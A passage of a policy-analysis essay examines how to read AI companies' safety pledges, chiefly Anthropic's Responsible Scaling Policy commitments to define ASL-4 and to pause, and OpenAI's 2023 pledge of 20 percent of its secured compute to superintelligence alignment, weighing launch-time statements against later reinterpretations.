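A critic made much the same accusation online that day, writing that Anthropic had reached ASL-3 without defining ASL-4 and had quietly walked back its commitment. An Anthropic employee replied that this was false, because the policy specified two ASL-4 thresholds, CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4, and the company had tested Claude Opus 4 against both. The critic later withdrew the accusation and apologized, recalling that the original commitment had been about thresholds and not safeguards.

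The retraction was partly right. Version 2.1 did contain an ASL-4 threshold in CBRN-4, which covers substantial help to a state's program for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But the critic was relying on memory and left out the evaluations. The employee was also mistaken, since Anthropic required only ASL-3 security for AI R&D-4, the ability to fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, and at least ASL-4 security for AI R&D-5, the ability to dramatically accelerate AI progress. Another participant asked where Anthropic had defined ASL-4. For CBRN-4, the company had said only that it expected to require the ASL-4 standards and would describe them in "a future update".

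### What "define" covered

The 2023 text rules out the narrowest reading, that thresholds alone were enough. Evaluations appear in three of the four passages, and in two of those Anthropic listed evaluations separately from capabilities.

Whether Anthropic also had to define the safeguards is harder to decide. The footnote about safety measures suggests that it did, as does the sentence in the Framework section where Anthropic said it would "define" ASL-2 and ASL-3 "now" and ASL-4 later. Its definition of ASL-3 in that document included both dangerous capabilities and safeguards, so a reader could reasonably expect the same for ASL-4. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, strengthened that expectation in November 2023 when he said in *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit* that ASL-4 "must be rigorously defined by the time ASL-3 is reached".

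But whenever Anthropic listed what it would define before training ASL-3 models, it left out safeguards. Its procedure also said that if a model came close to the next level, Anthropic would stop training until it had defined that level and put the containment measures in place. An ASL-4 evaluation had to be written before a model could trigger it, so the capabilities and evaluations would already be defined by then, most obviously leaving the safeguards. The best reading is therefore that Anthropic promised to define thresholds and evaluations before it trained ASL-3 models, and could write the safeguards later.

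In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had intentionally left ASL-4 and beyond "largely undefined" and had "hoped" to develop them in more detail. The passage is about safeguards, so it doesn't contradict the company's earlier statement that it had defined the thresholds. Still, "hoped" understates a policy in which Anthropic had used the word "commit".

The dated texts also show that the original promise never came due. It was in force from September 19, 2023 until the rewrite of October 15, 2024, and Anthropic classed its models as ASL-2 at the start and end of that period. When Claude Opus 4 came out, the promise was no longer in the policy. Critics can fairly object that Anthropic removed a promise before it became binding and explained the removal poorly, but the company did not break a promise that was still in force. Obsolete also described the deadline as slightly later than it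 was, writing that Anthropic had promised not to release an ASL-3 model before working out what ASL-4 meant, when the 2023 deadline fell during training.

It is unclear how detailed the evaluations had to be and where Anthropic had to publish them. The Anthropic employee pointed to the model card for Claude Opus 4, which describes the tests for the higher thresholds. That might count as defining them, but a document published at release cannot show that the tests existed before training. It is also unclear from the texts why the commitment disappeared in October 2024. Anthropic may have removed it deliberately and explained the decision only in March, or the drafters may have accidentally dropped it while rewriting the document and noticed later. Drafts of version 2.0, or the people who wrote it, could settle the question.

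## What developers said when they launched a policy

Dated copies show which words a developer published, but readers can still disagree about what those words meant. The best public evidence of their meaning is usually the explanation the developer gave when it launched the policy.

An explanation given at launch predates the dispute over the policy's meaning, and the people who give it often worked on the text or can ask someone who did. The developer also benefits when people believe the explanation. Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary developer that promised tests by "independent experts", tells a newspaper at launch that the experts will have no financial ties to the company. Because of that remark, lawmakers may delay a bill and researchers may take jobs at Larkfield. Having benefited from the strict reading, the company cannot fairly adopt a looser one when the tests become inconvenient.

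But developers also use a launch to promote the policy, so they tend to overstate it. A press officer may write "rigorous outside testing" without knowing who will choose the testers. Employees who argue about a policy online are speaking for themselves, and the company may not have checked their wording. People also drop qualifications when they talk, so interviews, such as Jan Leike's in 2023 about OpenAI's compute pledge, can be less precise than the document they explain.

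### Weighing a launch-time explanation

Six questions help to decide how much a statement is worth.

1. When did the speaker make it? Launch week is best. After the first public accusation, anything a developer says about the old text may be part of its defense.
2. Did the speaker help to write the pledge? A drafter knows what the words were for. A colleague who joined later can only report what people at the company believe.
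3. Did the company publish the explanation or repeat it? Ruben Bloom, a critic of Anthropic, recalls employees saying in 2022 that the company was committed to not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities. Mowshowitz, who quotes Bloom, had the same impression but concedes that Anthropic may never strictly have promised this. Private remarks leave that kind of doubt, and a statement on the company's own site does not.
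4. How specific is it? "We take safety seriously" fits every reading of a pledge. "We will stop training until the safeguards are ready" rules most of them out.
5. Was it against the speaker's interest? At launch, a developer wants its pledge to sound strict, so an admission that the pledge is weak deserves extra weight. In a later dispute the interest usually reverses, and the valuable admission is that the old promise was strong.
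6. Did the company leave a known misunderstanding uncorrected? Silence counts against a developer only if it knew how people were reading the pledge. If it did know, and benefited, it has little ground for complaint when they hold it to that reading.

### The promise to pause in Anthropic's 2023 policy

Anthropic committed, in bold type near the start of its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could scale faster than it could comply with the matching safety procedures. "Scaling" meant making models more capable, through more compute or better algorithms. Anthropic would pause training if it lacked the required security measures, and delay a release if safeguards against misuse were missing. The policy repeated the commitment in its list of initial commitments and in its instructions for what to do when a model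 triggered a test.

Other parts of the document suggest that Anthropic thought a pause could happen. It promised to manage its finances so that it could afford one, and to keep supplying customers with existing models in the meantime. It expected its most significant requirements for ASL-3, the next safety level, to be "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two. It also said that its internal forecasts of model capabilities were "not hard commitments", which suggests that it saw some other parts of the policy as hard commitments.

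Anthropic addressed competitors in two places. In a footnote about how to measure risk, it wrote that other companies' dangerous language models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. It also reserved the right to loosen its restrictions substantially in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, in a situation where AI would help in the defense. A commercial rival that was merely ahead and careless would not fit that description. In such an emergency, Anthropic would consult governments and, as far as possible, make its case in public.

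From the start, Anthropic could amend the policy, but only if its board approved the change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a panel with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic expected most changes to be "incremental", such as adding a safety level or adjusting a test.

### How Anthropic explained the promise

In its announcement on the same day, Anthropic (2023) wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind. The policy itself contained an explicit commitment, so by "implicitly" Anthropic probably meant only that the pause followed from the rest of the system. Anthropic also called its commitments a "current best guess" and predicted that rapid changes of course would "almost certainly be necessary". It gained little by admitting this at launch, so the admission is good evidence that Anthropic never offered the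 policy as permanent.

Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, is undated but uses the definitions of the first RSP, which Anthropic replaced in October 2024. Anthropic wrote that it was adopting the RSP "unilaterally" and that its commitment to pause was "perhaps the most notable aspect". Because the company chose to emphasize the pause in its own publication, it would be hard for it to argue afterwards that readers had made too much of a minor clause.

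At the Bletchley summit on November 1, 2023, Amodei told governments that if a system showed certain dangerous capabilities, "we will not deploy it or train more powerful models" until safeguards were in place. He knew the policy well, having spent 10 to 20 percent of his time on it over three months, written several drafts from scratch and proposed the system of safety levels. He advised other companies to make sure that missing a deadline in such a policy would affect their ability to continue training.

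He also had reason to sound strict in front of governments that were deciding how to regulate the industry. The speech is less precise than the policy. It left out the emergency exception and a procedure that let Anthropic resume training if it found that a test had been too cautious and replaced it. But the speech and the policy agree on the central point.

Employees were at least as firm. One, sharing the announcement in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, was delighted that the company had "formally committed" to the policy. When someone complained online that the RSP was unclear about when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior employee, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the sentence in bold. He called such complaints "exceedingly lazy takes", according to Mowshowitz's copy of the exchange.

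### Was it a conditional pause?

Some critics in 2023 objected to that description. One argued in an online discussion that the ASL-3 security requirements were a checklist Anthropic could complete whenever it chose to spend the money, and that for ASL-4 the company had promised little more than to publish a definition (a promise that later caused its own dispute). The critic could not imagine Anthropic wanting to continue and being unable to. In the critic's view, saying that the company had committed to pausing might be technically accurate, but it would give people too optimistic an impression.

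A defender of the policy replied that a conditional pause is supposed to stop the company until it meets the standard, and that this gives the company a reason to hurry, because it never has to stop if it meets the standard early. Hubinger thought the security conditions could cause a pause on their own. A prediction market at the time gave about a 35 percent chance that they would halt Anthropic for at least a month.

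The two sides disagreed about how much Anthropic would have to give up to keep the promise. Both accepted that Anthropic had said it would not continue past a certain point without better security, and the critic described the policy in nearly those words.

There was also a known way to make such a promise depend on competitors. METR, then called ARC Evals, had advised Anthropic on the RSP. In a 2023 introduction to policies of this kind, METR suggested that a developer's policy could let it keep scaling if other companies' scaling posed unacceptable risks and the developer had tried every other way to prevent it. A developer using the exception would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic's emergency exception was much narrower. The difference looks deliberate, although only the drafts could confirm it.

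Anthropic's 2023 pledge is best read as a promise to stop training, or hold back a model, whenever the required safeguards were not ready, regardless of what ordinary competitors did. The pledge applied as long as it remained in the policy. Anthropic did not say whether it could remove the pledge to avoid a pause.

### The wider exception of October 2024

The promise first depended on ordinary competitors in version 2.0. GovAI traces the change to a footnote where Anthropic wrote that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and press the US government to act.

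This was an amendment, since the wording had changed, but Anthropic did little to draw attention to it. In the changelog entry for version 2.0, Anthropic did not mention the new exception and wrote that it was "maintaining" its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. In the summary at the front of the same version, Anthropic described the 2023 policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures to keep the risks acceptable. It used the same description in version 2.2, which remained in force until February 2026.

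GovAI concludes that all of the commitments in the old RSP were conditional in principle. That is right for the policy from October 2024 onward but misleading for the first version, under which competition alone did not excuse breaking a commitment.

By then some outsiders doubted that the policy required a pause at all. Some time after the Seoul summit, a reader commented on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, an employee's launch post. The reader called Anthropic's presentation of the RSP misleading because the policy did not "strictly" require pausing and the reader did not expect the company to pause. Anthropic's staff could easily have seen the comment there. GovAI found that many people had taken the commitment as binding and that Anthropic "failed to correct that impression".

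Anthropic itself kept describing the policy as imposing a duty to pause, so there was little to correct on that point. It did not correct the impression that the duty would still hold once it became burdensome.

### What Anthropic said in February 2026

Version 3.0 ended the general promise to pause. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. It still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could greatly accelerate the work of top research teams. The first is when Anthropic has a clear lead but lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when every competitor with such a model has strong protections and Anthropic's are worse. Anthropic kept the appendix on competitors in version 3.4, from July 2026.

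Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave the most detailed explanation in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) and said the views were personal. Karnofsky helped METR develop the general idea of such policies in 2023, began advising Anthropic about a year after the first RSP, and joined full-time in January 2025.

| Question | Anthropic, September 2023 | Anthropic, February 2026 | Karnofsky, February 2026 |
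|---|---|---|---|
| Had Anthropic committed itself? | "we commit to pause the scaling" | The old policy "committed to implementing mitigations" | There were "implied unilateral commitments" |
| Did the commitment depend on competitors? | Only in an "extreme emergency" | It applied "without regard to" what other developers did | The policy "always had language in there" about competitors |
| Could Anthropic change it? | Yes, though most updates would be "incremental" | Yes, the policy was always "a living document" | Yes, Anthropic "always had the ability to revise" it |

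In version 3.0, in 2026, Anthropic said that its old promise had not depended on other companies, and called the new approach "a change from our previous RSP". This is an admission against interest, because it would have been convenient to say that the promise had always depended on them. If anything, Anthropic's account makes the old policy sound stricter than it was by the end, because it omits the exception added in 2024.

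The accompanying announcement was less direct. Anthropic wrote that the 2023 policy "stated that we should introduce" stricter safeguards when a model passed a threshold. The announcement did not mention the promise to stop if those safeguards were missing. Someone who read only the announcement would learn that Anthropic had adopted "more realistic unilateral commitments" but not that it had given up a commitment to pause. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, told TIME, "I don't think we're making any kind of U-turn." He played down the size of the change but did not offer a different meaning for the old words.

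Karnofsky did offer a partly different meaning. "Implied" is a weak word for a promise that Anthropic had printed in bold. "Impression" is also weak, and Karnofsky used it when wishing that the original policy had seemed less like unilateral commitments. The statement that the RSP always contained language about competitors who did not adhere to similar commitments is true of versions from October 2024 onward. The first version had an exception for rogue states and imminent catastrophe, which the statement stretches to cover ordinary commercial rivals.

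Still, Karnofsky said that Anthropic was responsible for the impression, and Oliver Habryka, one of the company's sharpest critics, agreed that Karnofsky had been clear and consistent about this for years. Karnofsky also wrote that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies, which he had hoped would lead to regulation. This hope may explain why he supported them, but it does not change what Anthropic told its readers in 2023.

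Another employee, Drake Thomas, gave nearly the opposite account. In remarks that Mowshowitz reproduces, Thomas said that much of the 2023 text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, had presented "a much more ironclad view of these commitments" than version 3.0 reflects. Thomas called this poor judgment and admitted being partly responsible. An employee had no obvious reason to make this admission unless it was true. Thomas added that no version of the RSP had made clear what a "commitment" was, or what should happen if Anthropic violated one.

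Hubinger defended his 2023 comments in the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that he had been answering a complaint that the conditions for a pause were unclear, and had never claimed that Anthropic could not change them. His account fits the 2023 exchange. But Habryka replied that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. He said Anthropic employees had told him on more than a dozen occasions that the RSP bound them to the mast, and that none of them had made this conditional on other companies adopting similar policies. These are a critic's recollections of private conversations with unnamed people, so they deserve less weight than the published texts, although Thomas's admission makes them more believable.

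Judging by these quotations, Anthropic openly amended its policy in February 2026. The company did not claim that the 2023 version had meant anything less than a commitment to pause. Karnofsky, speaking for himself, did reinterpret the earlier text, but only on how firm the commitment had been and how much it had depended on competitors.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics' objections

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

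Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but it found the thresholds too blurry for that. It explained that its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. Longer laboratory studies gave ambiguous results and took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies ended. Governments had moved slowly, and the security needed for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so that it could easily comply, but decided this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

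Karnofsky said the old policy also put enormous pressure on Anthropic's staff to conclude that a model was still below the higher thresholds. Declaring that it had crossed one would require a pause or slowdown that could badly damage the business. He did not think staff had made unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

GovAI accepted much of this reasoning and preferred an honest withdrawal to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. It had never thought a pause likely, but it pointed out that a pause would have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and that a report admitting high risk while justifying a release would not have the same effect. GovAI also feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitments but not the new reporting duties. It argued that if the problem really is collective action, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation.

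Other critics were more concerned with the broken expectation than with the new policy. Habryka thought the old RSP was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but still wanted the company held to account for having made the promise. A commenter on Karnofsky's post argued that people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, not to remove the commitment to pause, and that some had based career decisions on that commitment. Karnofsky replied that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what, or who had relied on it. The published texts show who promised what. As for reliance, Thomas agreed that the RSP had played some role in recruiting people who cared about safety.

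Whether Anthropic broke its word depends on the point the 2023 policy left open. By Karnofsky's account, the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years, and he saw no plausible way to meet the requirements in that time without a pause or something close to it. Anthropic therefore removed the promise when it had begun to look hard to keep. The 2023 text did not forbid this, but Anthropic had told readers to expect mostly incremental changes and had described substantial loosening only as a response to an extreme emergency. The critics have a good case that Anthropic disappointed an expectation it had encouraged, but a weaker case that it violated the policy's terms.

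The July 2026 *AI Safety Index* found that four developers had weakened or eliminated their pause commitments, but that finding does not distinguish between these complaints. Seven outside reviewers graded the companies on 37 indicators, relying largely on public policies, research and disclosures. Axios reported that the reviewers described the changes as "moving the goalposts" and that several of them share the Future of Life Institute's concerns about advanced AI.

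The finding is accurate for Anthropic, which eliminated the general commitment and kept a narrower one. "Moving the goalposts" could mean changing the rules openly or pretending that they had always been different, and Anthropic mostly changed them openly. The finding does not show which of these OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did. Determining that would require comparing each company's original pledge and launch statements with what it said when it made the change.

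## OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent of its compute

Anthropic published a new policy that dropped its promise to pause. OpenAI never published a new version of its compute pledge, so the dispute depends entirely on what the original wording of July 5, 2023 meant.

In the summary at the top of the launch post, OpenAI wrote that it was starting a new team to solve the problem within four years and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it wrote that it was dedicating this compute "over the next four years to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". Readers have disagreed about how much compute OpenAI pledged, by when it had to provide it, which teams could use it, and for what work.

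The wording of the pledge is well documented. Rob Wiblin read the summary aloud when he interviewed Jan Leike for the 80,000 Hours podcast two weeks after the launch. Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the longer sentence the same month in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*. Both quotations match the post on OpenAI's site. Two stored copies of the post list slightly different jobs, so OpenAI edited the page at least once, but the pledge is identical in both.

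### Which teams could use the compute

The phrase "this effort" in the summary is ambiguous. It comes just after a mention of the new team, so it could mean the team's work. It could also mean the whole attempt to solve the problem in four years, to which the team and the compute would both contribute.

The body of the post supports the wider sense. There, OpenAI dedicated the compute to solving a problem and did not say a particular team would receive it. In the next sentence, it called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected "many teams to contribute", some by developing methods and others by scaling them up.

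Leike explained the point twice that summer. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an episode of the AXRP podcast, Daniel Filan asked him to summarize the announcement. Leike said the compute was for "this effort", then rephrased it as "the effort of aligning superintelligence". He was more explicit with Wiblin, who suggested that the new team might have about the most compute per person anywhere. Leike replied that this was the wrong way to think about it, because the compute was "allocated to solve the problem, not necessarily for this particular team". For example, his team might develop a method, and another team better at running things on a large scale might then use much of the compute.

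Leike's answer is unusually good evidence. He had helped write the pledge, he answered ten months before the dispute, and his answer ruled out one of the two readings. It also went against his own interest, because as a head of the new team he had good reason to say that the compute belonged to it.

The pledge therefore did not end when OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, since the problem remained. Half a dozen people told Fortune (2024) that the team never received a fifth of the compute. Even if true, this would not prove a breach, because other teams might have been using the compute for the same purpose. But if OpenAI gave little to its "chief" bet, it should be able to say who else was doing the work.

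### What work counted

In the post, OpenAI described superintelligence alignment as the problem of how to ensure that "AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent". In a footnote, it said it had chosen "superintelligence" over "AGI" to stress a much higher level of capability.

OpenAI also described the new team's work as an addition to its existing work on the safety of "current models like ChatGPT" and on other risks, including misuse, disinformation, bias and overreliance. That sentence is about the team, not the compute, but another sentence dedicated the compute to superintelligence alignment. As the post defined that problem, it does not include stopping today's chatbot from producing slurs.

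Leike's account of how OpenAI had reorganized its staff also supports this reading. He told Filan that the old alignment team had two parts. One, called practical alignment, worked on the company's most capable existing models, especially GPT-4. After ChatGPT's success, that work moved to many other teams and came to involve more than a hundred people, perhaps hundreds. The other part, scalable alignment, studied problems that did not exist yet, and it became Superalignment. Leike told Wiblin that OpenAI still had to fix jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards) and monitor for abuse, but did so as part of its work on the ChatGPT product.

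Leike's description of the pledge suggests that practical alignment didn't count toward the 20 percent. He told Wiblin that the pledge was a step up of "a lot more" than three times from OpenAI's earlier investment in alignment. If practical alignment had counted, OpenAI would have met part of the pledge on the day it made it, with work already under way.

The boundary is still vague in places. OpenAI planned to study many of the problems on existing models. Leike hoped his team's techniques would help align GPT-5, and said this would show whether the research was useful. He described the governance team's work on measuring dangerous capabilities as "very related" to his own. He was sometimes loose about the purpose, telling Filan that the compute would go "towards alignment". A test for deception in a current model could reasonably count toward the pledge if researchers designed it to learn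 about later, smarter systems, but a filter for abusive messages could not.

### Twenty percent of what

"Secured" could mean the computers OpenAI was already using or everything it had arranged to get. Leike said in both interviews, in nearly the same words, that it meant everything OpenAI had access to at the time, plus everything for which it had placed purchase orders. So the total from which the 20 percent was to come was larger than the company's capacity in July 2023, but it did not include anything ordered later.

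Filan asked whether OpenAI would keep to the same proportion as it acquired more compute. Leike said, "it depends how things go." He said the researchers might need much less than 20 percent, or they might need a lot more and "have to go back and ask". He told both interviewers he was optimistic about getting more if they had a good plan for using it, but this was a prediction and did not commit OpenAI to providing it.

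One of Wiblin's listeners asked whether OpenAI was increasing its investment in capabilities much more than in alignment. Wiblin added that, as some people had pointed out, compute was growing every year, so 20 percent of what OpenAI had secured so far might be small compared with its later total. Leike didn't dispute this. He said people should compare the pledge with other investments in alignment, not with what OpenAI spent on making models more capable. Mowshowitz had noticed the same limit in July 2023, but still thought the amount was "far in excess of anyone's expectations".

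Leike also explained to Filan why the figure was 20 percent and not 5 or 80. OpenAI wanted a number large enough to show that it was serious. But a much larger number could have made people question whether the company could deliver it, given how much compute it needed to train its leading models.

One commenter on Mowshowitz's newsletter read the pledge differently and was "pretty sure" that it meant 20 percent of all the compute OpenAI would have for the next four years, unless the company ended up with more than it was projecting. The grammar allows something close to this, because "the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" could mean compute that OpenAI had already arranged to receive during those years. Under Leike's definition, though, the commenter would be right about the amount only if OpenAI had already ordered, by July 2023, nearly everything it was going to use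 until 2027.

### How others described the pledge

Several descriptions of the pledge left out that it covered only compute OpenAI had already secured. The table compares eight descriptions from the weeks after the launch. Four are news reports from AIwire, the South China Morning Post, Engadget (*OpenAI is forming a team to rein in superintelligent AI*) and The Decoder (*OpenAI launches new team to tackle superintelligence alignment*). The other four are Mowshowitz's newsletter, the Center for AI Safety's *AISN 14*, the entrepreneur Liron Shapira's opinion piece *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, and Wiblin's spoken introduction to the Leike interview.

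| Source | 20 percent of what | For whom or what |
|---|---|---|
| AIwire | Compute "secured to date over the next four years" | "this pursuit" |
| Engadget | "its currently secured compute power" | "the initiative" |
| The Decoder | "today's secured computing power" | "this goal" |
| Mowshowitz | "secured compute" | "solving the technical problem" |
| South China Morning Post | Compute power "it has secured over the next four years" | "solving this problem" |
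| Center for AI Safety | "OpenAI's compute" | The new team |
| Shapira | "its compute resources" | "its superalignment team" |
| Wiblin | "their computational resources" | The Superalignment "project" |

Four of the eight kept the limit in some form. The South China Morning Post dropped "to date", so readers could take its wording to include compute OpenAI had not yet bought. The other three dropped the limit altogether, including Wiblin, who was introducing an interview in which Leike had just explained it.

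Eight pieces are too few to show how the press in general handled the story, but most of the news reports kept the limit. The three pieces that dropped it were by people especially interested in the dangers of AI. These writers had no reason to flatter OpenAI, but "20% of OpenAI's compute" is shorter and more striking than the accurate version. In his launch thread, which Mowshowitz reproduced, Leike wrote that OpenAI was committing 20 percent of "its compute to date", and later shortened this to "20% of compute".

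Only the Center for AI Safety and Shapira said that the compute would go to the team. Most of the others said it would go toward the problem or the goal, as OpenAI had in the body of its post.

### What the limit does to the amount

The words "to date" matter because OpenAI's capacity was growing fast. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing capacity in the first year and triples it every year, to 300, 900 and then 2,700. That adds up to 4,000 units over four years. The table shows how much of that total the company would owe under different readings of a 20 percent promise.

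| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Share of the four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of all compute, every year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20 units every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2% |
| 20 units in all, used at 5 a year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 20 units in year 1, then 60 a year, because the company had already ordered 200 more | 20% | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 5% |

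People who left out "secured to date" were describing the version of the pledge in the top row. A fixed 20 units a year comes to a tenth of that row's total, and 20 units in all comes to a fortieth.

The gap between 20 units a year and 20 units in all comes from the word "compute", which can mean machines or the work that machines do. If OpenAI promised a fifth of its machines, researchers could use them for the full four years, but a fixed amount of computing, such as a number of machine-hours, could run out. Leike and Wiblin talked about the compute as a budget. Wiblin asked what would happen "if you run out", and Leike told Filan that the team wanted to spend it wisely and "not squander it". OpenAI never published a total for that budget. The row for 5 units a year assumes that the total was one year's output of the machines OpenAI had at the start, which is only one possibility and the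 least generous reading in the table.

Orders already placed make the pledge larger. In the bottom row, the company has 100 units in use on the day of its promise and another 200 on order for the following year. It has therefore promised 20 percent of 300 units, or 60, although it cannot provide them all until the new machines arrive. If it had also ordered the 600 units it would add in the third year, the promise would be 180 units from then on, and the share over all four years would be 11 percent. If it had ordered everything in advance, the share would be the full 20 percent, as the commenter on Mowshowitz's newsletter supposed.

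OpenAI has since published figures that can replace the invented ones. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), tied the company's growth to its computing capacity in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster*, OpenAI put this capacity at 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025, which is very close to tripling each year.

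A fifth of OpenAI's 2023 capacity is 0.04 gigawatts. That fixed amount would have been 6.7 percent of its capacity in 2024 and 2.1 percent in 2025, and would fall to 0.7 percent in 2026 if capacity tripled again. If OpenAI had already ordered all of its 2024 capacity by July 2023, the pledge would cover 0.12 gigawatts, which is 20 percent of capacity in 2024 and 6.3 percent in 2025.

These are rough estimates. The figures are for calendar years, while the pledge runs from July to July. Power is also an imperfect measure of computing, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. A fixed set of 2023 machines would therefore supply a smaller share of the computing than of the power. The largest unknown is what OpenAI had on order in July 2023. Leike told both interviewers that the total was "really a lot", but he gave no number.

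OpenAI could thus have kept its promise in full while devoting only a few percent of its compute to superintelligence alignment by 2025. A share below 20 percent in a later year does not by itself show that OpenAI broke the pledge.

### By when

The four years from the announcement end in July 2027, about seven months from now. Leike told Filan that the target for solving the problem was also "mid-2027", and that OpenAI would have to tell the public if it missed that goal. The company made no similar promise to report on the compute.

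The pledge also set no yearly minimum, and Leike's plans suggest that he expected to use most of the compute late. He wanted to build an AI system that could do alignment research itself and then run it on a very large scale. He allowed roughly two years for the open research problems and expected the work after that to be mostly engineering. By his account, his team still had a lot to do in July 2023 just to work out how to use the compute wisely. Low use in the first year would have been consistent with that plan.

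A promise with no schedule is also cheap to postpone. In the example of the company that triples its capacity every year, 20 units is a fifth of everything it has in the first year and less than 1 percent in the fourth. If it owes only 20 units in all, it could ignore its promise for three years and then meet it with a few days' worth of its total capacity. (Twenty units out of 2,700 is 0.7 percent of a year, or less than three days.)

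It is hard to believe that OpenAI's readers would have accepted this as the company's offer. OpenAI wrote in the present tense that "we are" dedicating the compute, not that it would do so by 2027. Leike told Filan that his team's strategy was to turn compute into alignment, and that the commitment mattered because "it tells us, 'Yes, there will be compute to do this'". A reserve gives researchers that assurance only if they can draw on it when they have a use for it. The best reading is that OpenAI had until July 2027 to provide the full amount, but had to make compute available earlier as the research needed it. If it turned down well-founded requests while the reserve was still unspent, it was not doing what it had announced, even if the deadline was still years away.

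### What OpenAI told the senators

On July 22, 2024, five U.S. senators asked Altman whether OpenAI would honor its pledge, which they described as being for "research on AI safety". If so, they wanted to know what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage it was providing. They cited the launch post and Fortune's report.

Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied on July 31 that OpenAI had promised AI safety "at least 20 percent" of the compute it had secured, to be provided over several years. He wrote that OpenAI had "always intended" the compute for safety work throughout the company rather than for a single team, and that it continued to uphold the commitment. The passage contains no figure for the compute provided so far.

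In his account, the launch post's "superintelligence alignment" became "AI safety", four years became "a multi-year period", and 20 percent became "at least" 20 percent. Kwon kept the limit to compute that OpenAI "had secured", but Altman left it out of his post the next day, as did NDTV, which reported that OpenAI would allocate 20 percent of "its computing resources".

One critic accused OpenAI online of "straightforward gaslighting". As far as the critic knew, everyone, including people at OpenAI, had understood the compute to be for Superalignment, though the critic admitted finding no very explicit statement of this. The critic also complained that most people confused 20 percent of the compute secured by July 2023 with 20 percent of all compute, and that OpenAI had done nothing to clear this up. The critic considered Kwon's sentence close to the most misleading possible way to state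 the limit.

The critic later reread the body of the post and published a correction. OpenAI had pledged the compute to superintelligence alignment, not to the Superalignment team. But the pledge did not cover work by the team that trains finished models to behave well, or short-term work by OpenAI's other safety teams. The critic still thought OpenAI had violated the spirit of the pledge by giving the Superalignment team neither the compute nor a plan for when it would get it.

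Kwon was right to deny that the pledge was for one team, which is a common mistake. His denial agrees with the launch post and with what Leike told Wiblin in 2023. But Kwon also broadened the pledge's purpose from superintelligence alignment, which many teams could work on, to safety work of any kind. Neither the post nor Leike's interviews support that change, so the critic has a better objection than the one Kwon corrected.

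The difference could be very large, because under Kwon's version OpenAI could count the computing used for ChatGPT's safety training and abuse monitoring, very little of which it could count under the original version. Leike had described that training and monitoring as separate work involving a hundred people or more.

OpenAI's leaders may have had a broader purpose in mind in 2023, but "always intended" is a claim about their thinking that only drafts or internal messages from the time could confirm. Such records would help show whether Kwon's letter was honest, but they would not change what OpenAI had told the public.

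The complaint about the limit is weaker, because Kwon's sentence, read carefully, does apply the 20 percent to what OpenAI had secured by the previous July. He could have been much clearer, especially since the senators had left the limit out of their question and were evidently asking about something bigger. Altman's post is harder to defend, because he left the limit out while claiming to repeat what the company had said "last july".

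### What OpenAI has said since

OpenAI appears not to have explained the pledge again since August 2024, though some later remarks relate to it indirectly. In April 2026, Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quoted an OpenAI employee who posts as roon and is on the alignment team. Roon wrote that the team still existed and was "one of the largest and most compute rich research programs" at the company. Roon also compared its work to that of the original Superalignment team, since both looked for deceptive behavior and ways to supervise a model's reasoning.

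If that is accurate, some of the compute was going to the kind of work OpenAI had promised to support. But roon did not say how much, and a research program can be among those with the most compute at OpenAI and still have a small part of the total, because the company also uses compute to serve its products. Mowshowitz did not believe that OpenAI had honored its commitments in this area. Altman was no more specific when The New Yorker pressed him about safety: "We still will run safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects."

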